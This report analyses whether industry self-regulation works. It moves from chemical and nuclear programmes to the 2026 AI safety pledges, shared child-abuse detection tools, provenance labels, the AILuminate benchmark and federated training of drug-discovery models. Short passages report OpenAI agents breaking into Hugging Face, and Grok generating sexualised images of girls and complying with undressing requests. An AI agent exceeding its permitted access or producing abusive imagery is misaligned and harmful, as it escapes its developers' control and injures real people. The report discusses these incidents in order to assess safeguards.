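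In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

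A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of the most dangerous kind counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size, in a given part of the industry, would normally emit in that year. A factory's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus this estimate, in standardised units. They averaged the factories of each company, giving more weight to the larger ones, and defined the company's improvement as the fall in this average from one year to the next. That gave them an equation to estimate:

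improvement = δ × membership + effects of other factors + error

Membership is 1 for participants and 0 for other companies, so δ measures how much faster members improve than comparable non-members. The other factors include the company's size, how well known it is, how polluting its part of the industry is, and its relative emissions at the start of the year.

| Estimate of δ, with its standard error | Companies | Factories |
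|---|---|---|
| Members compared with non-members | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.021 (0.008) |
| The same, after allowing for permanent differences | −0.070 (0.040) | −0.009 (0.021) |

All four estimates are negative, so members improved more slowly. The estimates in the first row are statistically significant but fairly small, with −0.045 being about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' annual improvement. Those in the second row are not significant, because a method that removes permanent differences uses only data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. For companies, the 95% range runs from about −0.15 to 0.01. The data therefore don't settle whether Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but they make a substantial benefit unlikely.

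Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could point to real progress. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began, and found that the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside the programme but only about 2 among members. The programme may have turned public attention to the companies outside it, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully at first, so that they looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy cuts left to make. The study looked only at emissions and might have missed gains in worker safety or emergency planning.

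The programme's design gives good reason to take the result seriously. Companies with high emissions for their size were more likely to join, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, known as adverse selection, and the temptation to do less after joining. Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

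The association eventually toughened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a security programme (Duke Chronicle, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped improve Responsible Care. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure whether AI companies keep their promises, but King and Lenox could do their work only because the law already required factories to report emissions. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish a yearly count of the harm their models do.

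### Why nuclear operators had more reason to comply

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and grades what they find. An engineer who runs a similar reactor knows where problems are often missed and has less reason to overlook them than the plant's own managers do.

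Insurance gives operators a financial reason to do well in INPO's inspections. They insure their plants through a mutual company that they own together, and it considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If an operator could save $5 million a year by neglecting maintenance, but a poor grade would add $7 million to its premiums, it would be better off maintaining the plant. The other operators also have a reason to insist on maintenance, because they share the cost of damage through the insurer.

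INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. They draw on a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His judgment is difficult to confirm by counting serious accidents because they are so rare. King and Lenox also note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition among them.

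AI developers could copy only part of the nuclear industry's system of peer inspection and shared insurance. A nuclear engineer learns little of commercial value by inspecting a plant in another region, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal. Outside evaluators such as those Amodei proposes would avoid that problem. The insurance would be harder to reproduce. Other developers did not have to share the cost when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a common insurer had covered such losses, they would have had a financial reason to ask about one another's test environments beforehand.

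Outside pressure seems to matter in other industries too. King concludes that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or the power of campaign groups to discipline members, have impartial outsiders check compliance, and give members a way to revise the rules. The AI pledges suggest that promises also need to be specific enough for someone to tell whether a company has kept them. No auditor could say whether a company had "advanced privacy", one of the White House promises. Companies also need something to lose by leaving, which Baidu apparently did not have.

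### The promises of 2026

Developers made three more joint promises in the autumn of 2026, and outsiders will find some of them much easier to check.

| | White House Accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch |
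| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | None among those attending |
| Something to check | Auditors and board committees by set dates | Independent tests and public reports on risks | No dated task |

The White House Accord is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. The six companies met officials on 3 December and, according to CNA, agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. These controls should keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, which is what went wrong in July. By 31 January 2027 the companies would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

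The Accord is easier to verify than the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor far more easily than whether it has empowered its safety team. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the deadlines cover hiring them, not publishing their findings, so a company could meet every deadline and keep an unfavourable report to itself. The companies also write the minimum standards, so a careless developer could set them low enough to pass.

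The Paris call is broader. BetaKit reports that its signers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. Google and Meta have not signed, though the call remains open to new endorsements. If an independent test now led Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back a model, Google or Meta could release a similar one and win the customers. The signers might still publish what they promised, because that hurts their business less than a delay does.

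The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding of these joint commitments. They came out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind and the best-known technologist behind them, said at the launch that the deep questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National. The principles are not meant to shape regulation, but officials may borrow from them because the British government hopes to form a coalition of countries that would regulate AI.

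No regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces any of the three promises. The White House comes closest to that role, because the companies agreed on the dates with its officials and have reason to want its goodwill. If a company has no external auditor when the December deadline passes, those officials will have to decide whether to name it publicly.

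## Do shared tools make generated content safer?

A company that has promised to deal with harmful AI-made images still has to find them among millions of ordinary ones. Companies have built shared safety tools, including software that detects images of child sexual abuse, signed records of where a file came from, and common tests of how often a model gives harmful answers. Evidence that a tool works would be a fall in some measured harm after companies began using it, not just a rise in the number of users.

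### Finding copies of known images

Hash matching starts with an image that a trained reviewer has confirmed as abusive. A program turns the file into a short string of digits, called a hash. A body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline, adds the hash to a list. When someone uploads a picture to a platform that uses the list, the platform hashes the picture and checks the list for a match.

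An exact hash almost never produces a false match, but it changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it misses a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format. A perceptual hash records the broad pattern of the picture, so similar pictures get similar hashes. PDQ, a free method from Meta that OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers, produces a hash of 256 binary digits. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits on average, while those of a picture and its resized copy may differ in only a few.

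The platform has to decide how many differences two pictures can have and still count as a match. If this limit is too strict, altered copies get through, and if it is too loose, the platform flags innocent pictures that look similar. Suppose users upload 100 million pictures, of which 1,000 are copies of images on the list. The invented rates below show how the two errors trade off.

| Threshold | Copies found | Copies missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
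|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: finds 70%, one false match per 100 million | 700 | 300 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Middle: finds 90%, one per million | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Loose: finds 97%, one per 10,000 | 970 | 30 | 10,000 | 9% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds 70 more copies but adds 9,900 false alarms. If nobody looks at the picture first, each false alarm could lead to someone losing an account or being reported to the police.

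Real platforms work on a much larger scale. Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection software, had 86 technology companies using its products in 2025. According to Thorn's *2025 impact report*, these companies processed 415.3 billion files and found 5.3 million suspected abuse files, or about one in 78,000. A rate of one false alarm per million files would have produced about 415,000 false alarms, and one per 100,000 would have produced 4.2 million, most of the files found. The total does not show how many of the suspected files a reviewer confirmed.

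### New images and the classifiers that look for them

A hash list covers only images that somebody has already found. An image generator makes a new picture each time, and that picture's hash will not be close to anything on the list. NCMEC now keeps a separate list for AI-generated abuse material, but it helps only when people share a generated picture that someone has already found and reported.

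Classifiers can look for images that nobody has reported. They are models trained on labelled examples, and they score each picture for how likely it is to show abuse. Thorn (2026) reports that in 2025 its software found nearly 1.5 million known files through hash matching, and its classifier flagged more than 3.8 million suspected new ones, about 72% of the total. However, a classifier's score is weaker evidence than a match with an image that a person has checked.

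A classifier's alerts are less reliable on a platform than in a laboratory test because abusive images are much rarer on the platform. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, 900 of its 901 alerts are correct. On 100 million uploads, of which 1,000 are abusive, it finds 900 but wrongly flags about 100,000 ordinary images, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. A company that relied only on the test result would hire far too few reviewers.

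On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for detecting child abuse material that is free for approved organisations. In OpenAI's early internal tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing system while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts on real traffic as new abuse material. If both figures applied to the same images, the new classifier would raise 520 alerts for every 1,000 from the existing system. About 374 alerts from each would be correct, so false alarms would fall from about 626 to 146.

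This is a measured improvement in functionality, and it spares reviewers much distressing work. However, OpenAI found about the same number of abusive images as before, so the gain in safety would have to come from companies that previously had no classifier.

OpenAI also published a model card, a document on how the classifier works and where it fails. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first for any classifier of this kind. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. If hundreds of small platforms adopt the same free classifier, they will tend to miss the same children, a particularly harmful case of monoculture. They would still catch more than they did without a classifier.

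Before that card appeared, buyers had very little information to judge by. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, call it an open secret that "no one can say how well those algorithms work". They report that organisations routinely give up on detection tools because they cannot evaluate them. A research project that ROOST announced on 10 November 2026 will compare the accuracy of the existing tools. Until the results are published, companies are sharing tools whose error rates outsiders mostly do not know.

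### ROOST and the cost of safety software

After a detection tool flags a picture, someone has to review it, record a decision and report to the authorities, and many small companies have no software for this. Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google founded ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) to supply it free (Engadget, *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*). The non-profit began in February 2025 with $28 million in funding.

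Osprey, one of its two main tools, which Discord donated, applies a platform's own rules to the stream of user activity and flags suspicious behaviour, such as many accounts acting together. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. The other tool, Coop, sends flagged content to human reviewers, shows them the context, carries out their decisions and files reports with NCMEC. One company with tens of millions of users estimated that it had cut its yearly spending on safety software by about 95% by running Coop itself, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. The head of Kyodo, a messaging platform, said that Coop had transformed how the platform protects children. Neither company gave figures for harm before and after adopting Coop.

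ROOST also helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against a company's written policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports the model's F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are correct with the share of violations found. A model that is correct in 80% of its alerts and finds 86% of violations has an F1 of about 83%.

| Model | F1 on OpenAI's moderation test | F1 on ToxicChat |
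|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, the general-purpose model it was built from | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the shared version | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal safety model | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Small companies can therefore use a model almost as accurate on these tests as the one OpenAI keeps for itself. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, so a platform with a serious problem in one area may need to train its own. The shared model also takes time and computing power to run.

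Sharing tools has been harder for child safety than for other areas. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed components, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. Coop now fills part of that gap by working with OpenAI's classifier, Google's equivalent and hash matching.

If more companies adopt these tools, the number of reports will probably rise. ROOST says that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers file few or none. It notes that the hotlines' figures reflect how much abuse people detect and report, not how much there is. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counted more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14% from a year earlier, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Child Safety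 Blueprint To Combat AI-Enabled Exploitation*. The number may have risen because criminals made more images or because companies found a larger share of them.

Surveys of victims avoid this problem because they do not depend on what a company detects. François and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 1,300 Canadian teenagers who had been sexually victimised online, in which 23% of the cases involved threats to show other people real or AI-made images. If researchers repeated such a survey every year among teenagers in general, a fall in the number of victims would be much better evidence than any count of reports.

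### Lantern and the signals companies pass on

Offenders often meet a child on one service, move the conversation to another and collect money through a third. Each company sees only its own part. The Tech Coalition began Lantern in 2023 to help companies connect these parts. When a member finds abuse, it acts on its own platform and can then share a signal, such as a web address, a hash, a search term or account details. Other members check the signal against activity on their own services. Lantern does not allow automatic enforcement, so a member must find a violation of its own policies before acting.

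By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled in Lantern, three of them financial institutions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* reports 983,602 signals for the year. Web addresses and hashes made up 96% of them, and only 6,941 contained account information. Compared with the figures in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, sharing had grown, but the results that members reported had not grown with it.

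| Members' actions after receiving signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Actions against accounts fell by 69%, and those against web addresses by 80%, even though the number of companies reporting outcomes rose from nine to 21. These actions were in addition to any the sender had already taken. The fall could mean that there were fewer offenders left to find or that the signals had become less useful. The Tech Coalition says that yearly changes partly reflect how companies track and report outcomes. It also wants members to share more recent signals and more than one piece of information about each offender, which suggests that many signals were out of date or contained too little information to match. A million signals are also a lot to review, and in 2025, 22 participants worked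 through the ordinary user interface and only five had connected their own systems.

Individual cases are better evidence than the totals, because they show who passed what to whom. In one case, Twitch shared signals that led Meta to the Facebook account of a head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. Meta found that he also appeared to be posing as a teenage girl on Instagram, and reported this to NCMEC. The police later arrested him. Twitch had already reported the original activity, so he might have been caught anyway, but the link to his other accounts seems to have come through Lantern.

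A second case supports the programme less strongly. Meta identified a 13-year-old girl in Brazil who appeared to have abused her infant sibling, and Brazilian police rescued the infant. Meta had reported the girl to NCMEC at the same time as it shared signals through Lantern, so that report probably led to the rescue. Lantern helped Discord and the file-sharing service MEGA remove related accounts and content.

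Very little of this concerns generative AI. Signals about AI-related abuse rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, still only 0.6% of the total. All were web addresses that social media companies had shared, most commonly links to "nudify" services that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Companies that sell AI products had contributed none, and the Tech Coalition planned to bring those companies in during 2026. The increase could come from more nudify services, more attention to them, or both.

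Sharing signals can also spread mistakes. BSR, a consultancy that the Tech Coalition hired to assess the programme's effects on human rights, warned that companies may close accounts on unsubstantiated signals, and that signals lose their context as they pass between platforms. An innocent person could lose access to several services at once. Lantern requires members to assess each signal themselves, but it publishes no figures for wrongful closures or successful appeals, so the harm from its errors is as hard to judge as its benefits.

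The Tech Coalition acknowledges in its *Annual transparency report 2025* that safeguards which prevent abuse are inherently difficult to measure. It often counts activity instead. Its *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* records 102 "mileposts" in response, 98 in prevention and 117 in detection, where a milepost is a change a company has made to a system or process. Adoption of Lantern has risen and some offenders have been stopped, but nobody has shown that children are abused less often as a result.

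### Safety by Design

Lantern and hash matching deal with abuse images after someone has made them. The Safety by Design principles, which Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human launched in April 2024, also ask developers to stop their models from producing such images. In the three stages set out by OpenAI (2024), developers should first remove abuse material from training data and test their models for misuse, then release models only after evaluating them for child safety, and keep looking for new abuse afterwards. Cleaning the training data matters because researchers have found abuse images in a public training set.

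Ten companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image-generation company Invoke joined in July, and Thorn (2025) lists 11 signatories. They also agreed to report on their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended a report every three months, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed to that, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The others chose annual reports, though the largest developers could presumably have produced quarterly reports more easily than the three small companies that promised them.

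The first annual update, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models that people had built to produce abuse images, and filtered several training datasets. The companies supplied these figures, and Thorn did not verify them. The figures also come without totals, such as the number of attempts made, so they don't show how much harmful content got through. A company that blocked 100,000 of 110,000 attempts one year and 300,000 of 400,000 the next would report three times as many blocks, even though the number that got through had risen from 10,000 to 100,000.

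The update is more useful on failures, because neither Thorn nor the companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate them. Some developers cleaned their data with general filters for adult content, which can miss abuse material. Removing all abuse material may still not be enough, since a model that has learned about children and adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them. Model-hosting sites and search engines did not consistently check for abusive tools. Thorn also saw no meaningful measures against people using coding models to build nudify services.

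The principles don't apply to companies outside the group. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not on Thorn's list of signatories. In late December 2025, Grok generated and posted an image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a Reuters count of 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok edit photographs so that people appeared to be wearing bikinis. Grok complied with about one in five. These incidents don't show that signing makes a difference, since careful companies are probably more likely to sign. But the progress reports need figures like the Reuters count. If Thorn sent the same set of prohibited text requests to every signatory's model each year, under suitable legal supervision, it could report the share that succeeded.

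### Signed records of where a file came from

Provenance tools address a different harm, the risk that people mistake a generated picture for a real one. The C2PA standard attaches a signed history to a file, which gives companies one way to make the disclosures that Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework recommends.

An image generator that follows the standard writes a record, called a manifest, for each picture it makes. The manifest names the tool, identifies it as an AI model, and includes the time of creation and an exact hash of the picture. The generator signs the manifest with a private key that only its developer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and hash the picture again. If somebody has altered the picture without updating the manifest, the hashes will differ and the check will fail. An editing program that supports the standard adds a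 new signed entry and keeps the old one, so a reader can follow the changes.

The signature proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the picture shows something true, since a person can photograph a staged scene with a camera that signs its files. A missing record also does not prove that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures have none.

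The provenance record normally travels inside the file as metadata, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload, which leaves the viewer's software nothing to check. A screenshot has the same effect. Developers can add an invisible watermark, or keep a copy of the record in a database and use a perceptual hash to find it again, but the platform still has to check for the watermark or search the database. Thorn found in 2025 that simple metadata had some value but was too easy to strip, and that almost no open-source releases had adopted provenance measures. Many of the tools that a determined deceiver would choose therefore lack these measures.

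Viewers see a label only if every step works. If 60% of generated images come from tools that sign them, half of the signed records survive the upload, and platforms display half of those that survive, viewers see a label on 15% of generated images. Raising the share of images from tools that sign to 90% would increase the labeled share only to 22.5%. If platforms instead kept and displayed every record, the labeled share would rise to 60%, even if no more tools adopted the standard.

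In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video, with its credentials attached, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. One video is a small test, but several of the companies that failed it had joined C2PA or promised to label AI content, and this had made little difference to what viewers saw.

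Displaying a label may not reduce the number of people deceived. To test this, researchers could show real and generated pictures to two groups, with labels for only one group, and compare how many generated pictures each group took to be real. Both groups would need to see some unlabelled fakes, because people who get used to labels may trust a fake more when it has none. Adoption of C2PA has risen among companies, but the share of generated content that carries a visible label seems to remain low.

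### A common grade for harmful answers

Shared tests could catch harmful content earlier than hashes or labels, because developers can run them before releasing a model. MLCommons launched its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It tests chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal guidance.

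MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps about 12,000 hidden for the official test. If all the prompts were public, a developer could train its model to refuse them without making it any less likely to answer similar ones. A set of other AI models then checks whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules, since people could not read so many replies quickly or cheaply.

The grade depends mostly on how the model compares with a reference built from openly available models. If the reference gave harmful replies to 2% of 12,000 prompts, or 240, the grades would be as follows.

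| Grade | Rule | Harmful replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies are harmful | Up to 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | Under 120 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | Up to three times the rate | 360 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the rate | Over 720 |

Two models with the same grade can therefore differ a lot in safety. A model with 130 harmful replies and one with 350 would both be graded Good. A model could also answer 13% of the prompts in one category harmfully and 0.5% in each of the other 11, and still be graded Good because its average would be about 1.5%. A charity that wanted a chatbot for distressed teenagers would need the result for suicide and self-harm rather than the average.

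Errors by the judging models can also change a grade. Suppose they catch every harmful reply but wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones as harmful. The reference's count of harmful replies rises from 240 to about 358, and the count for a model with 60 rises to about 179. Because the false alarms add nearly the same number to both counts, the model's rate appears to be just over half the reference's instead of a quarter, and its grade drops from Very Good to Good.

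AILuminate mostly tests single prompts and replies, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations, when acting as an agent, or against a new jailbreak. It also measures whether a model is safe, but not whether it is useful. A model that refused every request would be graded Excellent, so a buyer needs a separate test of wrongful refusals, like the one Anthropic ran on OpenAI's models in 2025.

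No developer appears to have said publicly that it retrained a model or delayed a release because of an AILuminate grade. Some may have done so privately, since the practice prompts let a company find faults before anyone else sees them. Even if a model's rate of harmful replies fell from one version to the next, AILuminate might not be the cause, because developers also improve their safeguards for other reasons. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing its scores on the hidden prompts before and after a specific repair, together with its rate of wrongful refusals. Unlike Lantern's totals or the Safety by Design reports, AILuminate counts the harmful answers to a fixed number of prompts, so its results could show a fall in harmful answers if one occurred.

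## Does pooled data make better generative models?

Companies that pooled their training data might build better models than any of them could alone, because training data largely determines what a model can do. Drug companies have tested this idea more thoroughly than chatbot developers have, and their gains have ranged from slight to large.

### Copying data or leaving it where it is

In the simplest kind of data pool, each company sends a copy of its records to a shared database, and every member can train on all of them. The ATOM consortium combines databases from government, industry and universities in this way for early drug research. In the eTRANSAFE project, companies shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

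A shared dataset is easy to check because anyone with access can remove duplicates and correct mistakes, but a company cannot take back a secret once its rivals have read it. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* calls a merged dataset the ideal solution but rules it out for drug research because of confidentiality and intellectual property. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that companies often refuse to share data even on compounds that failed. A rival can still learn from such data which disease the company was working on and which chemistry to avoid.

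Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners, who exchange only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed it at Google for mobile phones, which hold private messages and photographs that would improve a model but that users may not want to upload. Their method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

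1. A central server sends the current model, w, to the participants.
2. Participant k trains the model for a while on its own n_k examples and gets a slightly different model, w_k.
3. Each participant sends w_k back, but not its examples.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data: w = Σ(n_k/n)w_k, where n is the total number of examples.

Suppose a model has only one adjustable number, w, and predicts an output by multiplying the input by w. Company A has 300 measurements, which fit best when w is 3, and Company B has 100, which fit best when w is 1. The server starts with w = 2. A trains briefly and returns 2.1. B's inputs are twice as large as A's, so the same error in w produces larger prediction errors, and B's training moves w further, to 1.6. The server weights each result by that company's share of the measurements, computes 0.75 × 2.1 +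 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.975, and sends that out for the next round.

If each company takes only one small step between averages, w settles at 1.86, the same value as if one company held all 400 measurements. If each company trains until its own model stops improving before sending it, A always returns 3, B always returns 1, and the average stays at 2.5. Frequent averaging therefore gives a better model but requires more messages. Across four datasets, McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step, and their method worked well with participants whose data differed in amount and kind.

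### What an update can give away

The examples never leave the company, but someone who sees the update computed from them can sometimes reconstruct them. In a layer that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the correction to each weight for a single training example equals the correction to the constant times that weight's input. If the corrections to three weights are 0.6, −0.2 and 1.0, and the correction to the constant is 0.2, dividing the first three by the last gives the exact private inputs, 3, −1 and 5. An update that mixes many examples is much harder to undo, but *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) reconstructed images and text from the updates of small batches. The finished model can also leak information, because it often fits its training examples unusually well, which lets an attacker test whether a particular molecule was in the data.

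Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server with almost no loss of accuracy. In the example above, A would add 50 to its share of the average (0.75 × 2.1) and B would subtract 50 from its own (0.25 × 1.6). The server receives 51.575 and −49.6, which reveal nothing separately, but their sum is still 1.975. This doesn't protect A from B, because B knows the average and its own contribution and can calculate that A's update was 2.1. With five companies, each could work out only the combined contribution of the other four. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to notice when a company sends a corrupted one.

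Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, but it does reduce accuracy. Each participant, or the server, adds random noise so that the result would look nearly the same with or without any one record. If companies want the average of some numbers between 0 and 1, the noise at a fairly strong privacy setting shifts the answer by about 0.001 with 1,000 numbers and about 0.1 with ten. The noise therefore does the most harm to companies with little data, which have the most reason to join a pool. A drug company may also want to hide its whole research programme, not just one molecule. If the noise had to hide one company's average among five, the typical error at the same setting would be 0.2.

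Apheris, a German company that runs federated training for drug makers, describes another safeguard in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. It attacks the trained models to check that they do not reveal proprietary data. Such tests are useful, but a better attack may later succeed where these failed.

### The small gains of MELLODDY

Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, were the first to train models together without revealing their data. Their project, MELLODDY, ran from 2019 to 2022. The models predicted how a given molecule would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether it would block a certain protein, but did not generate new molecules.

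Each company put its molecules into a standard format, trained on its own servers and shared only model updates. The companies trained the lower layers of the model together, while each kept private final layers for its own laboratory tests, so no company had to reveal what it was testing for.

The benefit of such a project is hard to measure. If Company A trains on a molecule and Company B has a near-copy in its test set, the joint model may do well on B's copy because it has already trained on nearly the same molecule, while B's own model has not. Pooling would then look more useful than it is. Researchers normally avoid this by grouping similar molecules and keeping each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. But as *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains, the ten companies could not compare their molecules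 directly, because knowing which of a rival's molecules resemble your own is sensitive. They needed a rule that each company could apply in private and that would still put similar molecules in the same group at every company.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that the pool covered more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds in about 40,000 laboratory tests. It also reports that all ten companies' models improved, but modestly. The joint model closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score for yes-or-no predictions and 2% for numerical ones. On yes-or-no predictions, the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. A model that scored 0.70 would rise to 0.712, and a numerical model that started at 0.35 would rise to 0.363.

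Another measure, roughly how often a model can give a definite answer at a chosen level of confidence, rose by a median of 12%. This may have mattered more in practice than the very small change in accuracy, because chemists could use the model on more molecules.

The companies did not benefit equally. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, recalled that partners who put in a lot of data "didn't get much out", while those who put in little got more. We should expect this if extra data helps a company less as its own collection grows. It also makes a consortium hard to sustain, because the company with the most useful data has the least reason to join. A pool could pay its largest contributors or select its members. Eli Lilly selects the members of TuneLab, which lets other companies use some of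 Lilly's models if Lilly can train on their data. More than 600 companies applied when it launched in 2025, and Lilly had admitted only about 50 by April 2026.

### Five companies and a generative model

A later project, OpenFold3, used a generative model and achieved a much larger gain. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University led the project, an open reproduction of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Given a protein and a small molecule, the model predicts the three-dimensional structure they form together. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement, much as an image generator turns random noise into a picture.

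Such models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. By Apheris' count, only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have determined many more but keep them secret. In March 2025, AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson agreed to use their private structures to fine-tune OpenFold3, which means training the existing model further (Apheris, *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data*, 2025). Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). Together they brought 20,167 structures, which roughly tripled the supply of data relevant to drugs. The wider AI Structural Biology Network has nine members, who choose which projects to join.

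Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how five companies trained a model together. Their scientists first agreed on a common format, quality thresholds and a way to split the test data without showing it to one another. Each company then ran 16 processors for nearly a month. The model was too large to send after every step, so the companies averaged their versions every ten steps. Each of these rounds lasted until the slowest company had sent its update of about two gigabytes. A company that takes 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round adds more than three hours over 500 rounds.

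The companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the results.

| Share of 1,056 test structures | OpenFold3 before | After joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction of the contact between protein and molecule | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Molecule in the correct position (within two ten-billionths of a metre) | 28.9% | 46.8% |

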